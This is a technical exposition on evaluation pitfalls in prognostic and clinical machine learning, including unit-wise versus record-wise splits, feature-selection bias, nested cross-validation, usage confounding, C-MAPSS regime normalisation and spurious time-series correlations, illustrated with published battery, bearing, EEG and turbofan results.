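*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with four imaginary people and a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here, and a model tested on a person it has not seen would be right about half the time. But if each person contributes ten records and the records are split at random, nearly every test record matches a training record from the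 same person, with the same speed and diagnosis. The model then scores 100% by memorising the diagnosis that goes with each person's speed.

Saeb and colleagues found a similar effect in real data, using smartphone motion recordings of 30 people performing six activities. The data had 10,299 records, each covering 2.56 seconds. Under record-wise cross-validation, which splits the records without regard to who produced them, a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) had an error of about 2%, whether the data came from two people or thirty. When they held out whole people, the error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with thirty. Everyone had performed all six activities, so the forest could not have inferred the activity from the person's identity alone. It more likely had learned how each person walks or climbs stairs.

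Checking which estimate is right on real data would require a further group of new people, so Saeb and colleagues also simulated patients and healthy subjects. Holding out whole subjects gave error estimates close to the errors on newly simulated subjects. Splitting by record gave estimates that were far too low, particularly with few subjects. They also reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, and found that 28 had split by record. The median reported error was 5.6% in those papers and 13.0% in the others.

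Holding out whole units corrects the estimate of a model's performance, but it doesn't stop the model from learning the units' identities. M. A. Little's published reply, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (2017), discusses "an important problem that subject-wise cross-validation does not fix". A model that has learned identities will now get a poor score, but the model itself will be unchanged.

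### The same model on familiar and new units

Switching from one split to the other usually changes the training set as well. Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Charging Phase Health Indicators for Battery State-of-Health Estimation*, estimated state of health from charging data for four cells that NASA had cycled. They compared five-fold cross-validation on shuffled cycles with training on three batteries and testing on the fourth:

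| Model | RMSE, cycles shuffled | RMSE, battery held out |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.12% | 5.08% |
| XGBoost | 2.22% | 4.65% |
| CatBoost | 2.23% | 5.07% |
| LightGBM | 2.30% | 4.63% |

The average error more than doubled, from 2.22% on shuffled cycles to 4.86% on held-out batteries. The random forest went from the best model to the worst, and LightGBM went from worst to best. The differences between models are small, and with only four batteries, another set could easily produce a different order.

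Part of the error on new batteries was a constant offset. For one battery, the predictions were off by 2.61 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.30, so the offset accounted for 56% of the squared error. A model can learn such an offset if the training set includes other cycles of the same battery. But Le and Nguyen point out that holding out a battery leaves only three for training. Their comparison can't show how much of the increase in error comes from this loss of variety.

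Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, removed this ambiguity by training a neural network once and changing only the test set. The network's task was to detect faults in bearings from vibration signals. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a signal with a given fault gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 50%. The averages for networks trained on raw signals were:

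| Dataset | Only unseen bearings | Including training bearings in a new condition | Later parts of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Ottawa | 87.3% | 90.2% | 99.9% |
| Paderborn University | 54.3% | 86.9% | 98.6% |
| Case Western Reserve University | 63.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A new condition means a different load or speed, except in the Ottawa dataset, where it means a more severe fault. On the Paderborn data, the network performed close to chance on new bearings, but did well on familiar bearings under a new condition. A test that holds out only operating conditions therefore doesn't show whether a model will work on a replacement bearing.

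For the Case Western data, each network trained on only three recordings, one for each type of fault, and scored perfectly on the same three bearings under other loads. Each faulty bearing in that dataset has only one fault size, so the unseen bearings also had faults of a different size. Some of the drop to 63.2% on the unseen bearings may come from the change in fault size rather than the network's reliance on bearing identity.

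The Ottawa results changed less when Vieira and colleagues added familiar bearings to the test set. They replaced only some of the test signals, and the Ottawa researchers had recorded every bearing both healthy and faulty. Recognising a bearing could suggest what type of fault it would develop, but not whether the fault had developed yet. Recognising a unit helps a model most when each unit has only one label.

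Vieira and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with three features that weakly indicated a fault and 48 features that each identified one bearing. They knew that the three fault features allowed an accuracy of at most 90.3%. On test samples from the training bearings, both logistic regression and a small decision tree exceeded this limit, which they could do only by using the features that identified bearings. Logistic regression did better than the tree on these samples, but the tree did better on new bearings once there were at least four training bearings.

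The same team directly tested the effect of adding bearings by varying the number of training bearings per fault type in the Ottawa data from one to four. They adjusted the training time so that every network processed about the same number of samples. Average scores on unseen bearings rose with the number of training bearings, as we would expect from the effective sample size, although the experiment did not estimate ρ.

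Splits that put the same bearings in both the training and test sets are still common. In a sample of 18 papers from 2025, Vieira and colleagues found eight that split the data at random, nine that split by operating condition or a similar property, and one that did not describe its split. All 18 reported scores above 94%.

### Larger drops in medical data

Medical studies often have many short recordings from few people. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, compared the two ways of splitting on three public datasets. They used an ensemble of decision trees on hand-designed features and a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of EEG recordings. The accuracies were:

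| Dataset | Trees, segments shuffled | Trees, people held out | Foundation model, segments shuffled | Foundation model, people held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU: 84 people, 60 seconds each | 95.4% | 82.3% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| RepOD: 28 people, 720 seconds each | 97.5% | 64.7% | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| SU-SZ: 77 people, 100 seconds each | 94.4% | 64.9% | 88.8% | 59.4% |

Broad pretraining did not prevent the drop from shuffled to held-out accuracy. With both methods, the drop was smallest for MSU, which has the most people and the shortest recordings. The trees had both their highest shuffled accuracy and their lowest held-out accuracy on RepOD, which has the fewest people and the longest recordings. The datasets also differ in the patients' ages and the equipment, so recording length is only one possible explanation.

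Racz and Csukly also screened 95 published papers on the same task. The median highest reported accuracy was 97% for evaluations with leakage and 86% for those without. The papers used different data and models, so the 11-point gap is weaker evidence than the experiments. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* reports a comparable effect in 121 children. Models based on hand-designed features lost more than 24 percentage points when the test held out whole children instead of segments.

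### Choosing a split for batteries

BatteryLake offers two alternatives to its random protocol. The "temporal" protocol trains on each cell's early cycles and tests on its late ones, while the "cross-cell" protocol holds out whole cells. Zhu and colleagues supply eight types of baseline model but don't report prediction errors under any of the three protocols, so their paper doesn't show how much the choice of protocol matters for batteries.

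Twelve of the collection's 41 registered datasets have completed the full preparation process, and these contain about 323,000 cycles from roughly 720 cells. If ρ were 0.9, those cycles would be equivalent to about 800 independent observations. For a question about how datasets differ, such as whether a feature works in a new laboratory, the number of independent observations is closer to 12.

*MagBridge-Battery* (2026), a dataset of partly synthetic battery measurements, includes two splits so that users can measure the inflation. In the recommended split, each cell appears in only one part. The other split has 59 cells that appear in more than one part, and the developers advise against reporting results from it.

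The best split depends on how someone will use the model. If a manufacturer wants to predict the life of new cells, the test must hold out whole cells. If an operator wants to forecast the future of a battery that has already supplied data, the same battery may appear in the training and test sets, but the test data must come later. This can be a hard test too. In a preliminary analysis, Le and Nguyen found that models trained on early cycles had a negative R² on late ones, because the late cycles covered states of health absent from the training data.

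### Selection bias

Having few units causes a second problem when researchers choose among many features. Suppose a feature has no relation to lifetime, and its correlation with lifetime is calculated from six units. If the values follow a normal distribution, the correlation has a 0.01 probability of being at least 0.917 in absolute value. Among 100 independent noise features, the probability that at least one reaches this level is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. With 124 units, the threshold for the same 0.01 probability is only about 0.23. A search through 100 noise features could still produce a statistically significant correlation, but a correlation of 0.23 is too weak to be mistaken for a good single-feature indicator.

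The feature that performs best in a search does so partly by luck, so it will usually perform worse on new units. The resulting overestimate of its performance is called selection bias. Attia and colleagues' percentile search was open to this bias.

Counting windows as units makes the problem worse. Across six units, noise produces a correlation at least as strong as 0.5 31% of the time. If the feature is constant within each unit and an engineer enters each unit 1,000 times, the correlation is still 0.5, but standard software will report a p-value near zero. When 6,000 examples are treated as independent, a correlation of only 0.033 is significant at the 0.01 level, so almost any feature that differs between units will pass.

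Cross-validation does not reveal selection bias if the feature is selected before the units are split. A search through noise features might find one whose correlation with lifetime is 0.917 across all six units, so that a straight line accounts for 84% of the variation. Leave-one-out cross-validation then refits the line to five units at a time and predicts the lifetime of the sixth. If every unit has the same influence on the line, each error is 1.5 times as large as in the original fit, and R² is still about 0.64. This looks like success on held-out units, but the search had already used all six lifetimes. On new units, the feature would do worse than guessing the mean.

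Ambroise and McLachlan described this error in 2002 in gene studies, where researchers often choose among thousands of genes using few tissue samples. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes*, a later paper on gene selection, treats it as the most severe form of selection bias. A milder form occurs when researchers build several sets of genes from the training samples, pick the set that does best on the validation samples, and report that same result. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification* cites an experiment in which selection bias produced perfect classification of entirely fake data.

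Racz and Csukly measured the size of this effect in the EEG datasets. They ruled out shared segments by averaging the features over each person's recording, which left one example per person, and then reduced several hundred features to ten. Choosing the ten before cross-validation raised the accuracy from 80.8% to 90.9% for MSU, from 56.4% to 63.8% for RepOD and from 72.8% to 81.4% for SU-SZ. Choosing first made almost no difference in their earlier pipeline, which kept half of the features and had many segments per person. The bias seems to depend on the share of features kept and the number of examples, though the two pipelines also used different classifiers.

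### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation repeats the whole search for every held-out group. With units as the items to divide, it works as follows:

1. Divide the units into outer groups, keeping all windows of a unit together.
2. Set one outer group aside.
3. Divide the remaining units into inner groups. For each candidate feature set and model setting, fit the model on all inner groups but one, measure its error on that one, and repeat until every inner group has served as the test.
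4. Choose the candidate with the lowest average inner error and refit it to all the units outside the set-aside group.
5. Predict the set-aside group once and record the error.
6. Return to step 2 with the next outer group. When every group has had its turn, average the recorded errors.
7. To build the model for actual use, run the inner search once more on all the units.

Every other step that learns from data also belongs inside the loops. The average in step 6 estimates the error of the whole procedure, including its search, not of any single feature. Each outer round may choose different features. *Enhancing Interpretability of Gene Signatures with Prior Biological Knowledge* uses this variation by keeping only the genes that appear in a minimum number of the resulting lists, an idea related to stability selection.

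With six units, 100 candidate features and one unit per group, the inner loops require 6 × 5 × 100 = 3,000 fits, each to four units. Nested cross-validation removes the optimistic bias caused by searching over features, but the final estimate is still imprecise because it averages only six errors.

Vieira and colleagues used an alternative that takes less computation. For the Ottawa data, they chose the network's settings on five random splits of the 20 bearings, then measured its performance on 100 other splits. Every split kept training and test bearings apart, but a test bearing in the second stage could have influenced the settings chosen in the first. They argue, probably correctly, that averaging over many splits dilutes this influence. But the 100 splits reuse the same 20 bearings, so they are no more independent than 1,000 windows of one bearing, and a standard error that treated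 them as independent would be much too small.

### The voltage windows of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues' incremental-capacity feature is a useful case because both the dataset and the search for the feature's voltage window were large. The search allowed 121 voltage limits, which make 7,260 pairs. Dropping the 120 pairs only 0.01 volts apart leaves 7,140 windows for each statistic, such as the mean or the variance.

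Li and colleagues do not say whether this search used only training cells, though they do say so for the next step, which chose a few features from the candidates. Their reported correlation of −0.848 for the winning feature appears to cover all 225 cells. If the search also used all 225, the test cells' lifetimes influenced the choice of window, and the later cross-validation could not have detected this.

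Luck alone cannot explain the correlation. If 7,140 independent noise features were tested on 225 cells, about one should reach a correlation of 0.25 in absolute value. A stricter calculation counts the 60 or so groups of identically cycled cells instead of individual cells, which raises that threshold to about 0.47. Overlapping windows are far from independent, so the search effectively covers fewer than 7,140 independent features.

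The search could still have exaggerated the feature's advantage. Over the full voltage range, the mean change had a correlation of −0.668 with log lifetime, slightly weaker than ΔQ variance's, so the feature's whole advantage comes from the choice of window. Much of this advantage is probably real, since the windows on either side, from 3.0 to 3.6 and from 3.9 to 4.2 volts, had correlations of only −0.143 and −0.097. But nobody had tuned ΔQ variance to these cells, so the comparison somewhat favours the new feature.

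Any leak would matter most for the 49 shallow-discharge cells, which were meant to test the model outside its training range. Li and colleagues have released their data and code, so other researchers could repeat the search using only the 116 training cells. If the best window stayed close to 3.60–3.90 volts, the reported test errors would need little correction.

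## Features that record how a unit was used

Researchers often vary how they use the units in a training set to get a wide range of lifetimes from a small number of units. This variation can make a feature look more informative than it is. For example, fast charging wears out a battery sooner and also changes the voltages, currents and temperatures measured during charging. A feature computed from those measurements may predict lifetime only because it reflects the charging protocol.

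### A common cause of the feature and the lifetime

A cell's lifetime depends on its usage and its own state, which varies slightly between cells because of manufacturing. Usage can affect a feature directly, as when a higher current shortens charging time, and such a feature partly records the settings. Usage can also affect a feature by damaging the cell, as when fast charging ages it and so changes its discharge curve. A feature that responds only to this damage still describes the cell.

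Usage is a confounder: it affects both the feature and the outcome, so the two correlate even if the feature contains nothing about the individual cell. A model can exploit this correlation as long as new cells get the same mix of usage, with the same effects on lifetime. If engineers use every cell alike, usage cannot help the model tell them apart. If they use cells in a new way, the learned relation may not hold. Suppose the training cells had different charging currents but the same temperature. A model that infers lifetime from the current would predict about the same life for two cells charged at the same current, one at 30 °C and the other at −10 °C.

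A line fitted to several protocols at once combines two slopes. Let u be the feature's variance between protocol averages and w its variance among cells that share a protocol. If lifetime follows slope p across the protocol averages and slope c among cells with the same protocol, the fitted slope is

b = (up + wc) / (u + w).

If u = 0.9, w = 0.1, p = −1 and c = 0, the feature identifies the protocol but contains no information about the cell. If other differences between cells add 0.1 to the variance of lifetime, the total variance is 1. The fitted slope and the correlation are then both −0.9, and R² is 0.81.

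When the line is applied to new cells that all follow one protocol, its expected squared error is 0.1 + 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.181, even if its average prediction is right. The lifetimes of these cells have a variance of only 0.1, so R² is −0.81. The squared error is close to the 0.19 in the training population, but the lifetimes now vary so little that predicting their mean for every cell would give a lower error. A low error on identically used cells therefore doesn't prove that a model can predict which ones will last longer.

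### Protocol settings, charging data and discharging data

Geslin, van Vlijmen and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting the appropriate features in battery lifetime predictions*, measured how much usage information contributes to predictions for the 124 cells of Severson and colleagues. Those cells suit the purpose because they had many charging protocols but only one discharging protocol. Geslin and colleagues sorted features into three classes:

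- class 0: the settings of the charging protocol, with no measurements from the cell;
- class 1: features of the charging data, which depend directly on the protocol;
- class 2: features of the discharging data, which the protocol affects mainly through ageing.

They computed the charging and discharging features in the same way, so that any difference in accuracy would come from the data. Each feature was the share of time over ten cycles that a signal, such as voltage or current, spent in a certain range, for example between 3.5 and 3.6 volts. They trained random forests and elastic nets on 80% of the cells, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

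The models that used only protocol settings had these errors:

| Model | Training MAPE | Test MAPE | Standard deviation of test MAPE across splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the training mean | 40.4% | 41.2% | 7.4% |
| Protocol settings, elastic net | 29.6% | 29.7% | 4.4% |
| Protocol settings, random forest | 16.9% | 26.4% | 4.3% |

The settings alone, with no measurements from the cells, lowered the test error from 41.2% to 26.4%. The forest's training error was much lower, which suggests that it partly memorised particular protocols. The 124 cells shared 72 protocols, so a random split would often put cells with the same protocol on both sides. The forest's error might be higher than 26.4% on new protocols.

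The charging features predicted lifetime better than the settings did, and features from cycle 1 worked as well as features from cycle 150. If they worked mainly by measuring wear, they should have improved as wear accumulated, as the discharging features did. The discharging features had much higher errors when Geslin and colleagues used only the first few tens of cycles, but approached the accuracy of the charging features after more than 100. When Geslin and colleagues added the protocol information to every model by hand, all the models had about the same error. This is good evidence that the charging data's early advantage came from the protocol.

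The result does not depend on one way of computing features. The pattern was similar with seven of the features that Severson and colleagues had designed, although the best models' errors were about five percentage points higher.

### Testing on identically cycled cells

Five of the charging protocols had at least six cells each. Geslin and colleagues removed the cells for one of these protocols at a time, trained and tested a charge model and a discharge model on the remaining cells, and then applied both models to the removed cells. In the table, "5.0C to 67%, then 4.0C" means charging at 5.0C until the cell is 67% full and then at 4.0C. A current of 5C would supply the nominal capacity in 12 minutes. The "mixed" columns give the errors on test cells with many protocols.

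| Protocol | Cells | Mean life in cycles (standard deviation) | Charge model, mixed | Discharge model, mixed | Charge model, same protocol | Discharge model, same protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0C to 67%, then 4.0C | 6 | 1,116 (402) | 13.3% | 18.8% | 35.9% | 25.0% |
| 5.6C to 19%, then 4.6C | 7 | 963 (138) | 13.1% | 19.2% | 7.0% | 10.2% |
| 5.6C to 36%, then 4.3C | 8 | 931 (126) | 15.3% | 22.5% | 8.1% | 11.7% |
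| 5.3C to 54%, then 4.0C | 8 | 1,074 (121) | 14.9% | 22.7% | 18.2% | 18.0% |
| 4.8C to 80%, then 4.8C | 9 | 1,032 (550) | 17.3% | 21.0% | 13.4% | 20.0% |

For the 5.0C protocol, the charge model went from clearly better than the discharge model to clearly worse. For the 5.3C protocol, it was no longer better. For the other three protocols, both models had lower errors than on the mixed cells, and the charge model was still better. Averaged over all five, the charge model's advantage shrank from 6.1 percentage points to 0.5. Without the 5.0C protocol, which has only six cells, the advantage on identically cycled cells would have been 3.3 points.

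Geslin and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The cells in the two 5.6C protocols had similar lifetimes, close to the dataset's average, which made them easy to predict. In the 4.8C protocol, three cells that lasted more than 1,600 cycles dominated the errors. No protocol had more than nine cells, but earlier work they cite found that even models with three or fewer parameters need at least 9 to 13 repeats. The charging protocols were also so aggressive that differences between protocols outweighed differences between cells.

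If lifetimes are roughly normal, the standard deviations imply that guessing the average life of each 5.6C protocol would give an error of about 10%. The discharge model's low error was about the same, and the charge model's was somewhat lower.

Predicting the same lifetime for all nine cells in the 4.8C protocol would give an error of at least 18%, because three of them lived much longer than the rest. The charge model's error was 13.4%, so its features must have recorded more than the protocol and helped to distinguish cells that shared it. They may have reflected the state of individual cells, or something else that differed between them, such as the production batch.

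The experiment also changes two things at once, because the removed cells have no variation in usage and their protocol is new to the model. A model could rank the cells correctly and still have a large error because it mispredicted the protocol's average. Measuring how well each model ranks the cells within a protocol would separate the two problems, though the result would be imprecise with only six to nine cells.

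### When usage information helps

Geslin and colleagues call it data leakage when a model uses protocol information to predict differences between identically cycled cells, because this makes the model look better at that task than it is. The term does not fit every task. Someone choosing between charging protocols needs to know how they affect lifetime, and a car's battery management system can record how the driver has used the battery. Leaving out this information would make the predictions worse for no benefit.

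How a model uses the information also matters. When Li and colleagues added depth of discharge as a third feature, the error on shallow-discharge cells rose. Using the operating conditions to group the cells worked better. They calculated a measure of stress, the square root of charging rate times depth of discharge, and used it to divide the cells into four groups, each with its own line in a hierarchical model. With the same two measured features, this model's error on the shallow-discharge cells was 21.8%, compared with 24.4% for a single line. Its error on the deep-discharge cells was slightly higher, 16.9% compared with 16.0%.

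Grouping also showed where the predictions were less certain. The model's two-standard-deviation range was about ±4.5 weeks for the two groups under the most stress and ±10.5 weeks for the group under the least stress, which had only 12 training cells. A manufacturer setting a warranty could use that difference even if the predictions were no more accurate.

Features should therefore match the intended use. The first two columns below follow the uses that Geslin and colleagues describe:

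| Intended use | How people use the units | Usage features |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing cell designs | All alike | Leave out |
| Sorting out weak cells in a factory | All alike, for a few cycles | Leave out |
| Studying or choosing operating conditions | Differently, on purpose | Include |
| Predicting the life of a battery in a vehicle | Differently, with a recorded history | Include |
| Reusing an old battery | Differently, with no recorded history | Unavailable |

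The test set should also match the intended use, so a test for factory sorting needs cells that share a protocol. In *Empirical Calibration and Conditional-Reliability Diagnostics for Bearing RUL Prediction under Operating-Regime Shift*, a study of ten bearings, Yang, Wang and Wang (2026) hold out ranges of load and speed and warn that mixed splits can hide a loss of accuracy under new conditions.

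A model fitted to the settings alone is a useful baseline in either case. If the measured features do not improve on it, they add no useful information about the individual units.

### Engines that fly under changing conditions

A single unit's usage can also change from one cycle to the next, and these changes can hide wear. The standard example comes from C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation), NASA's computer model of a large turbofan engine. NASA used it to generate public datasets that give three operating settings (altitude, speed and throttle position) and 21 sensor readings for each cycle. Training engines run until they fail. The data for test engines stop earlier, and a model has to predict how many cycles remain.

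Ramasso and Saxena (2014), in *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets*, describe four main subsets:

| Subset | Operating conditions | Fault types | Training engines | Test engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| FD002 | 6 | 1 | 260 | 259 |
| FD003 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| FD004 | 6 | 2 | 249 | 248 |

According to NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025), the single condition is sea level. The faults are wear in the high-pressure compressor and, in FD003 and FD004, also wear in the fan. (NASA's page gives the two FD004 engine counts the other way round.)

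In *Operating Condition-Invariant Neural Network-based Prognostics Methods applied on Turbofan Aircraft Engines*, Pasa, Medeiros and Yoneyama (2019) plotted the sensor readings of an FD001 engine, and some showed a clear trend towards failure. They could not see the trend in an FD002 engine, because normal changes between the six operating conditions were far larger than the changes due to the fault. A single raw reading from such an engine mostly indicates the conditions of that flight.

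### Regime-wise normalisation

The usual remedy is to compare each reading only with others from the same operating condition, or regime. Engineers call this regime-wise normalisation, or baselining. It was already part of some winning entries in a 2008 prediction competition that used C-MAPSS data. The version in Adeel (2026), in *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS*, works as follows:

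1. Take the records of the training engines and group them by the three settings. Adeel uses k-means clustering, which assigns each record to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until the groups settle. With k = 6, it recovers the six simulated conditions.
2. For each condition r and sensor s, calculate the mean μᵣₛ and standard deviation σᵣₛ of the training readings.
3. Assign each record of a new engine to the condition with the nearest centre, using only its settings.
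4. Replace the sensor reading x with z = (x − μᵣₛ) / σᵣₛ. If the sensor is practically constant under that condition, divide by 1 instead.
5. Give the z values to the model, along with any moving averages or trends computed from them.

Test engines contribute nothing to the means or standard deviations, which prevents data leakage.

In an invented example, a sensor averages 1,400 under one condition and 1,100 under another, with standard deviations of 8 and 6. If an engine spends half its cycles under each, the readings average 1,250 overall, with a standard deviation of about 150. If wear raises a reading under the second condition by 12 units, the rise is only 0.08 of the overall standard deviation. The rise is much easier to detect when the reading is compared only with others under that condition, where it is 2 standard deviations.

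How much normalisation helps depends on what else the model receives. In *Auditing Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS Remaining Useful Life Evaluation*, Gupta (2026) trained three kinds of small neural network in 1,080 runs, leaving the operating settings out of the inputs. Regime-wise normalisation lowered the RMSE by an average of 4.39 cycles on FD002 and 7.40 on FD004, and it helped in all 90 matched comparisons on each subset. It made no difference on FD001 and FD003 because they have only one operating condition, which makes it the same calculation as ordinary standardisation.

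Adeel found a much smaller effect in models that also received the settings. For XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, normalisation lowered the RMSE from 29.20 to 28.18 cycles on FD002 and from 30.38 to 29.08 on FD004. A tree can split the records by altitude or speed before it splits them by a sensor reading, which can achieve part of what normalisation does. The two studies also used different models, so the settings may not explain the whole difference.

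The unnormalised models in this comparison were also at a disadvantage because their inputs included moving averages over the last ten cycles, which mixed readings from different conditions. When Adeel averaged the last ten readings from the same condition and gave the model the condition as an input, the error on FD004 fell to 28.09 cycles without normalisation. This is 0.99 cycles lower than with normalisation, though the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. On FD002, normalisation still did slightly better. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing each reading with others from the same condition, and normalisation is one way to do that.

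### What normalisation can remove

Subtracting a regime's average can remove wear as well as the effects of usage. *A self-organizing map and a normalizing multi-layer perceptron approach to baselining* (Baptista, Henriques and Goebel, 2021) cites a warning from earlier work that the method preserves the pattern of wear only if each condition is equally likely at every cycle.

Suppose a sensor reading rises steadily by 10 units over an engine's life, and every engine flies under condition A for the first half and condition B for the second. The reading averages 2.5 units above its starting value under A and 7.5 under B. Normalisation subtracts the average for the current condition, so a new engine gets 0 − 2.5 = −2.5. An engine halfway through its life, which has just switched to B, gets the same value, 5 − 7.5 = −2.5.

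One possible correction is to calculate the averages from early cycles, when engines are still healthy. Adeel tried this with the first 30 cycles and got almost the same errors as before, 28.04 on FD002 and 29.06 on FD004. But this correction doesn't work for a regime that never occurs early in an engine's life, and a regime absent from the training data has no average to use. Adeel also tested a method that predicts each sensor reading from the settings by linear regression and keeps the difference. This method can be applied to new settings, but its results are reliable only if the linear relationship holds outside the training range.

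Removing the effects of usage can also discard a real cause of failure. In the original C-MAPSS data, an engine's past flights do not affect when its fault begins, so the operating condition is mostly a nuisance. *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) presents a newer version, N-CMAPSS, in which past flights do affect when the fault begins. Each engine flies only short, medium or long flights, and a fault begins once a component has gone through more energy than it can withstand. In three example engines, abnormal wear began after 36 cycles of short flights, 24 of medium flights and 19 of long ones.

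A model for these engines should include flight length as an input, even if it also uses normalised sensor readings. Likewise, a model for batteries that keep one charging protocol for life should include the protocol. Subtracting each protocol's average from the features and lifetimes would help a factory find unusually weak cells, but it would remove the differences between protocols that someone comparing them wants to predict.

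Normalisation can also change which inputs a model relies on. Adeel divided each XGBoost prediction into contributions from its inputs. With normalisation, the average size of the cycle count's contribution fell from 21.2 to 9.2 cycles on FD002 and from 15.0 to 6.2 on FD004. Without it, the changing conditions obscured the signs of wear, and the model relied more on how long an engine had already run.

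## Features that record elapsed time

The simplest input to a lifetime model is the time a unit has already run. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) defines remaining life as R(t) = T − t, where T is the time of failure. T is constant within one run, so remaining life falls in a straight line. Any feature that rises or falls steadily over the run will correlate strongly with it. Wear can produce such a trend, but so can a drifting sensor or a test that starts in winter and ends in summer.

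The drift need not be large. Suppose a signal changes at a constant rate by a total of D over the run, with random noise of standard deviation σ. For evenly spaced readings, the correlation with time has a size of

D / √(D² + 12σ²).

A signal that drifts linearly by ten noise standard deviations over a run has a correlation of 0.94 with elapsed time. Many sensor signals in C-MAPSS drift steadily and act as proxies for wear, according to *Integrating Survival-Based Aging Models with Data-Driven RUL Prognostics* (2026). Simulated wear can explain this drift in C-MAPSS, but signals from real machines may drift for other reasons.

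### A clock as a lifetime model

A model could predict remaining life as T̄ − t without using the sensors, where t is the elapsed time and T̄ is the average lifespan of the training units. Its error for a unit with lifespan T is T̄ − T at every moment. Within each run, its predictions correlate perfectly with remaining life.

Let lifespans have mean μ and standard deviation s. If every unit has equal weight and evenly spaced readings, remaining life has a variance of μ²/12 + s²/3 over all readings. The clock's expected squared error is s² if T̄ equals μ, so

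R² = 1 − s² / (μ²/12 + s²/3).

The clock's R² is 0.88 if the standard deviation of lifespan is 10% of the mean, 0.59 if it is 20%, and −0.17 if it is 40%. A clock can therefore do well on held-out units if they last about as long as the training units. If they last 70% longer, its average prediction is too low by 70% of the training lifespan.

Age is a useful feature when new units resemble old ones, and engineers have long estimated reliability from failure times alone. But a model that uses sensor data should predict better than one that uses only age, and a high R² doesn't show that it does.

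### Unrelated series that trend together

Statisticians have studied a more general form of this problem for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate. From 1866 to 1911, the two had a correlation of 0.95. By the usual significance test, the odds against such a correlation arising by chance were many millions to one. Both had fallen over the period, but Yule saw no plausible common cause.

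That test assumes that successive observations are independent. To see what happens when they are not, Yule drew numbered discs from a bag and kept a running total, which forms a random walk. He correlated 600 pairs of independent walks, each ten steps long. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.51, compared with 0.32 in a similar experiment with unrelated random numbers. He also built smoother series, in which one rise tends to follow another. For these, about 58% of the correlations were beyond ±0.8 and more than a third were beyond ±0.9. A short piece of a smooth series usually either rises or falls, so two such pieces tend to correlate strongly, whether positively or negatively.

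Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often a regression shows a "significant" relation between independent random walks. They simulated walks of 50 steps and tested at the 5% level, repeating each experiment 100 times. They found a significant relation 76% of the time with one explanatory series and 96% of the time with five. With five, the average R², corrected for the number of series, was 0.59. In a separate run with one series, the average absolute t-statistic was 4.5, compared with about 0.8 in theory for independent data.

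A sensor whose readings follow a random walk can correlate with remaining life by chance, and longer records do not prevent this. Nelson and Kang, in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that regressing a random walk on time gives an R² of about 0.44 regardless of the length of the series. Remaining life is a linear function of time within a run, so regressing such a sensor on remaining life gives the same R², which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66, positive or negative.

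Using ranks instead of raw values hardly helps either. Xie and Zhu (2026) proved in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* that Spearman's rank correlation between two independent random walks does not approach zero as the walks get longer. Its standard deviation approaches 0.471, only slightly below the 0.49 for ordinary correlation. Their result is for two random walks, but a wandering signal's rank correlation with a clock should be at least as misleading, since the clock never changes direction.

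Granger and Newbold recommended comparing changes instead of levels. When they did this with the random walks, the rate of false findings fell to 8% with one explanatory series and 6% with five. This remedy doesn't work within a single run, because remaining life falls by exactly one every cycle, so its changes have no variation to explain.

Comparing different units at the same age removes the effect of elapsed time. If every unit is at cycle 100, any difference in remaining life is a difference in lifespan. Severson and colleagues computed ΔQ variance from the same two cycles for every cell, so its correlation of −0.93 with lifetime does not come from elapsed time, though the feature may still fail for other reasons.

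### Scores for health indicators

Engineers often choose a health indicator by scoring how it behaves over complete runs. *Identifying Optimal Prognostic Parameters from Data* (Coble and Hines, 2009) gives formulas for three such scores, each meant to range from 0 to 1.

- Monotonicity measures how consistently the indicator moves in one direction. For a run of n readings with n₊ rises and n₋ falls, it is |n₊ − n₋| / (n − 1), averaged over the units.
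- Prognosability measures how closely the values at failure agree. It is exp(−SD(x_fail) / mean|x_start − x_fail|), where SD is the standard deviation across units.
- Trendability measures whether the curves have similar shapes. For each unit, add the share of steps on which the indicator rises to the share on which its slope increases. Trendability is 1 minus the standard deviation of this sum across units.

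A plain clock scores 1 on monotonicity because it always rises. It also scores 1 on trendability, since its curve is a straight line for every unit. Its value at failure is the unit's lifespan, so its prognosability is exp(−s/μ). The table compares these values with indicators that Coble and Hines scored:

| Indicator | Monotonicity | Prognosability | Trendability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration of a good indicator | 1.00 | 0.976 | 1.00 |
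| The same indicator with added noise | 1.00 | 0.789 | 0.935 |
| Illustration of a poor indicator | 0.500 | 0.264 | 0.026 |
| Turbofan indicator chosen by eye | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.817 |
| Turbofan indicator chosen by algorithm | 0.933 | 0.909 | 0.805 |
| Clock, lifespans varying by 10% | 1.00 | 0.905 | 1.00 |
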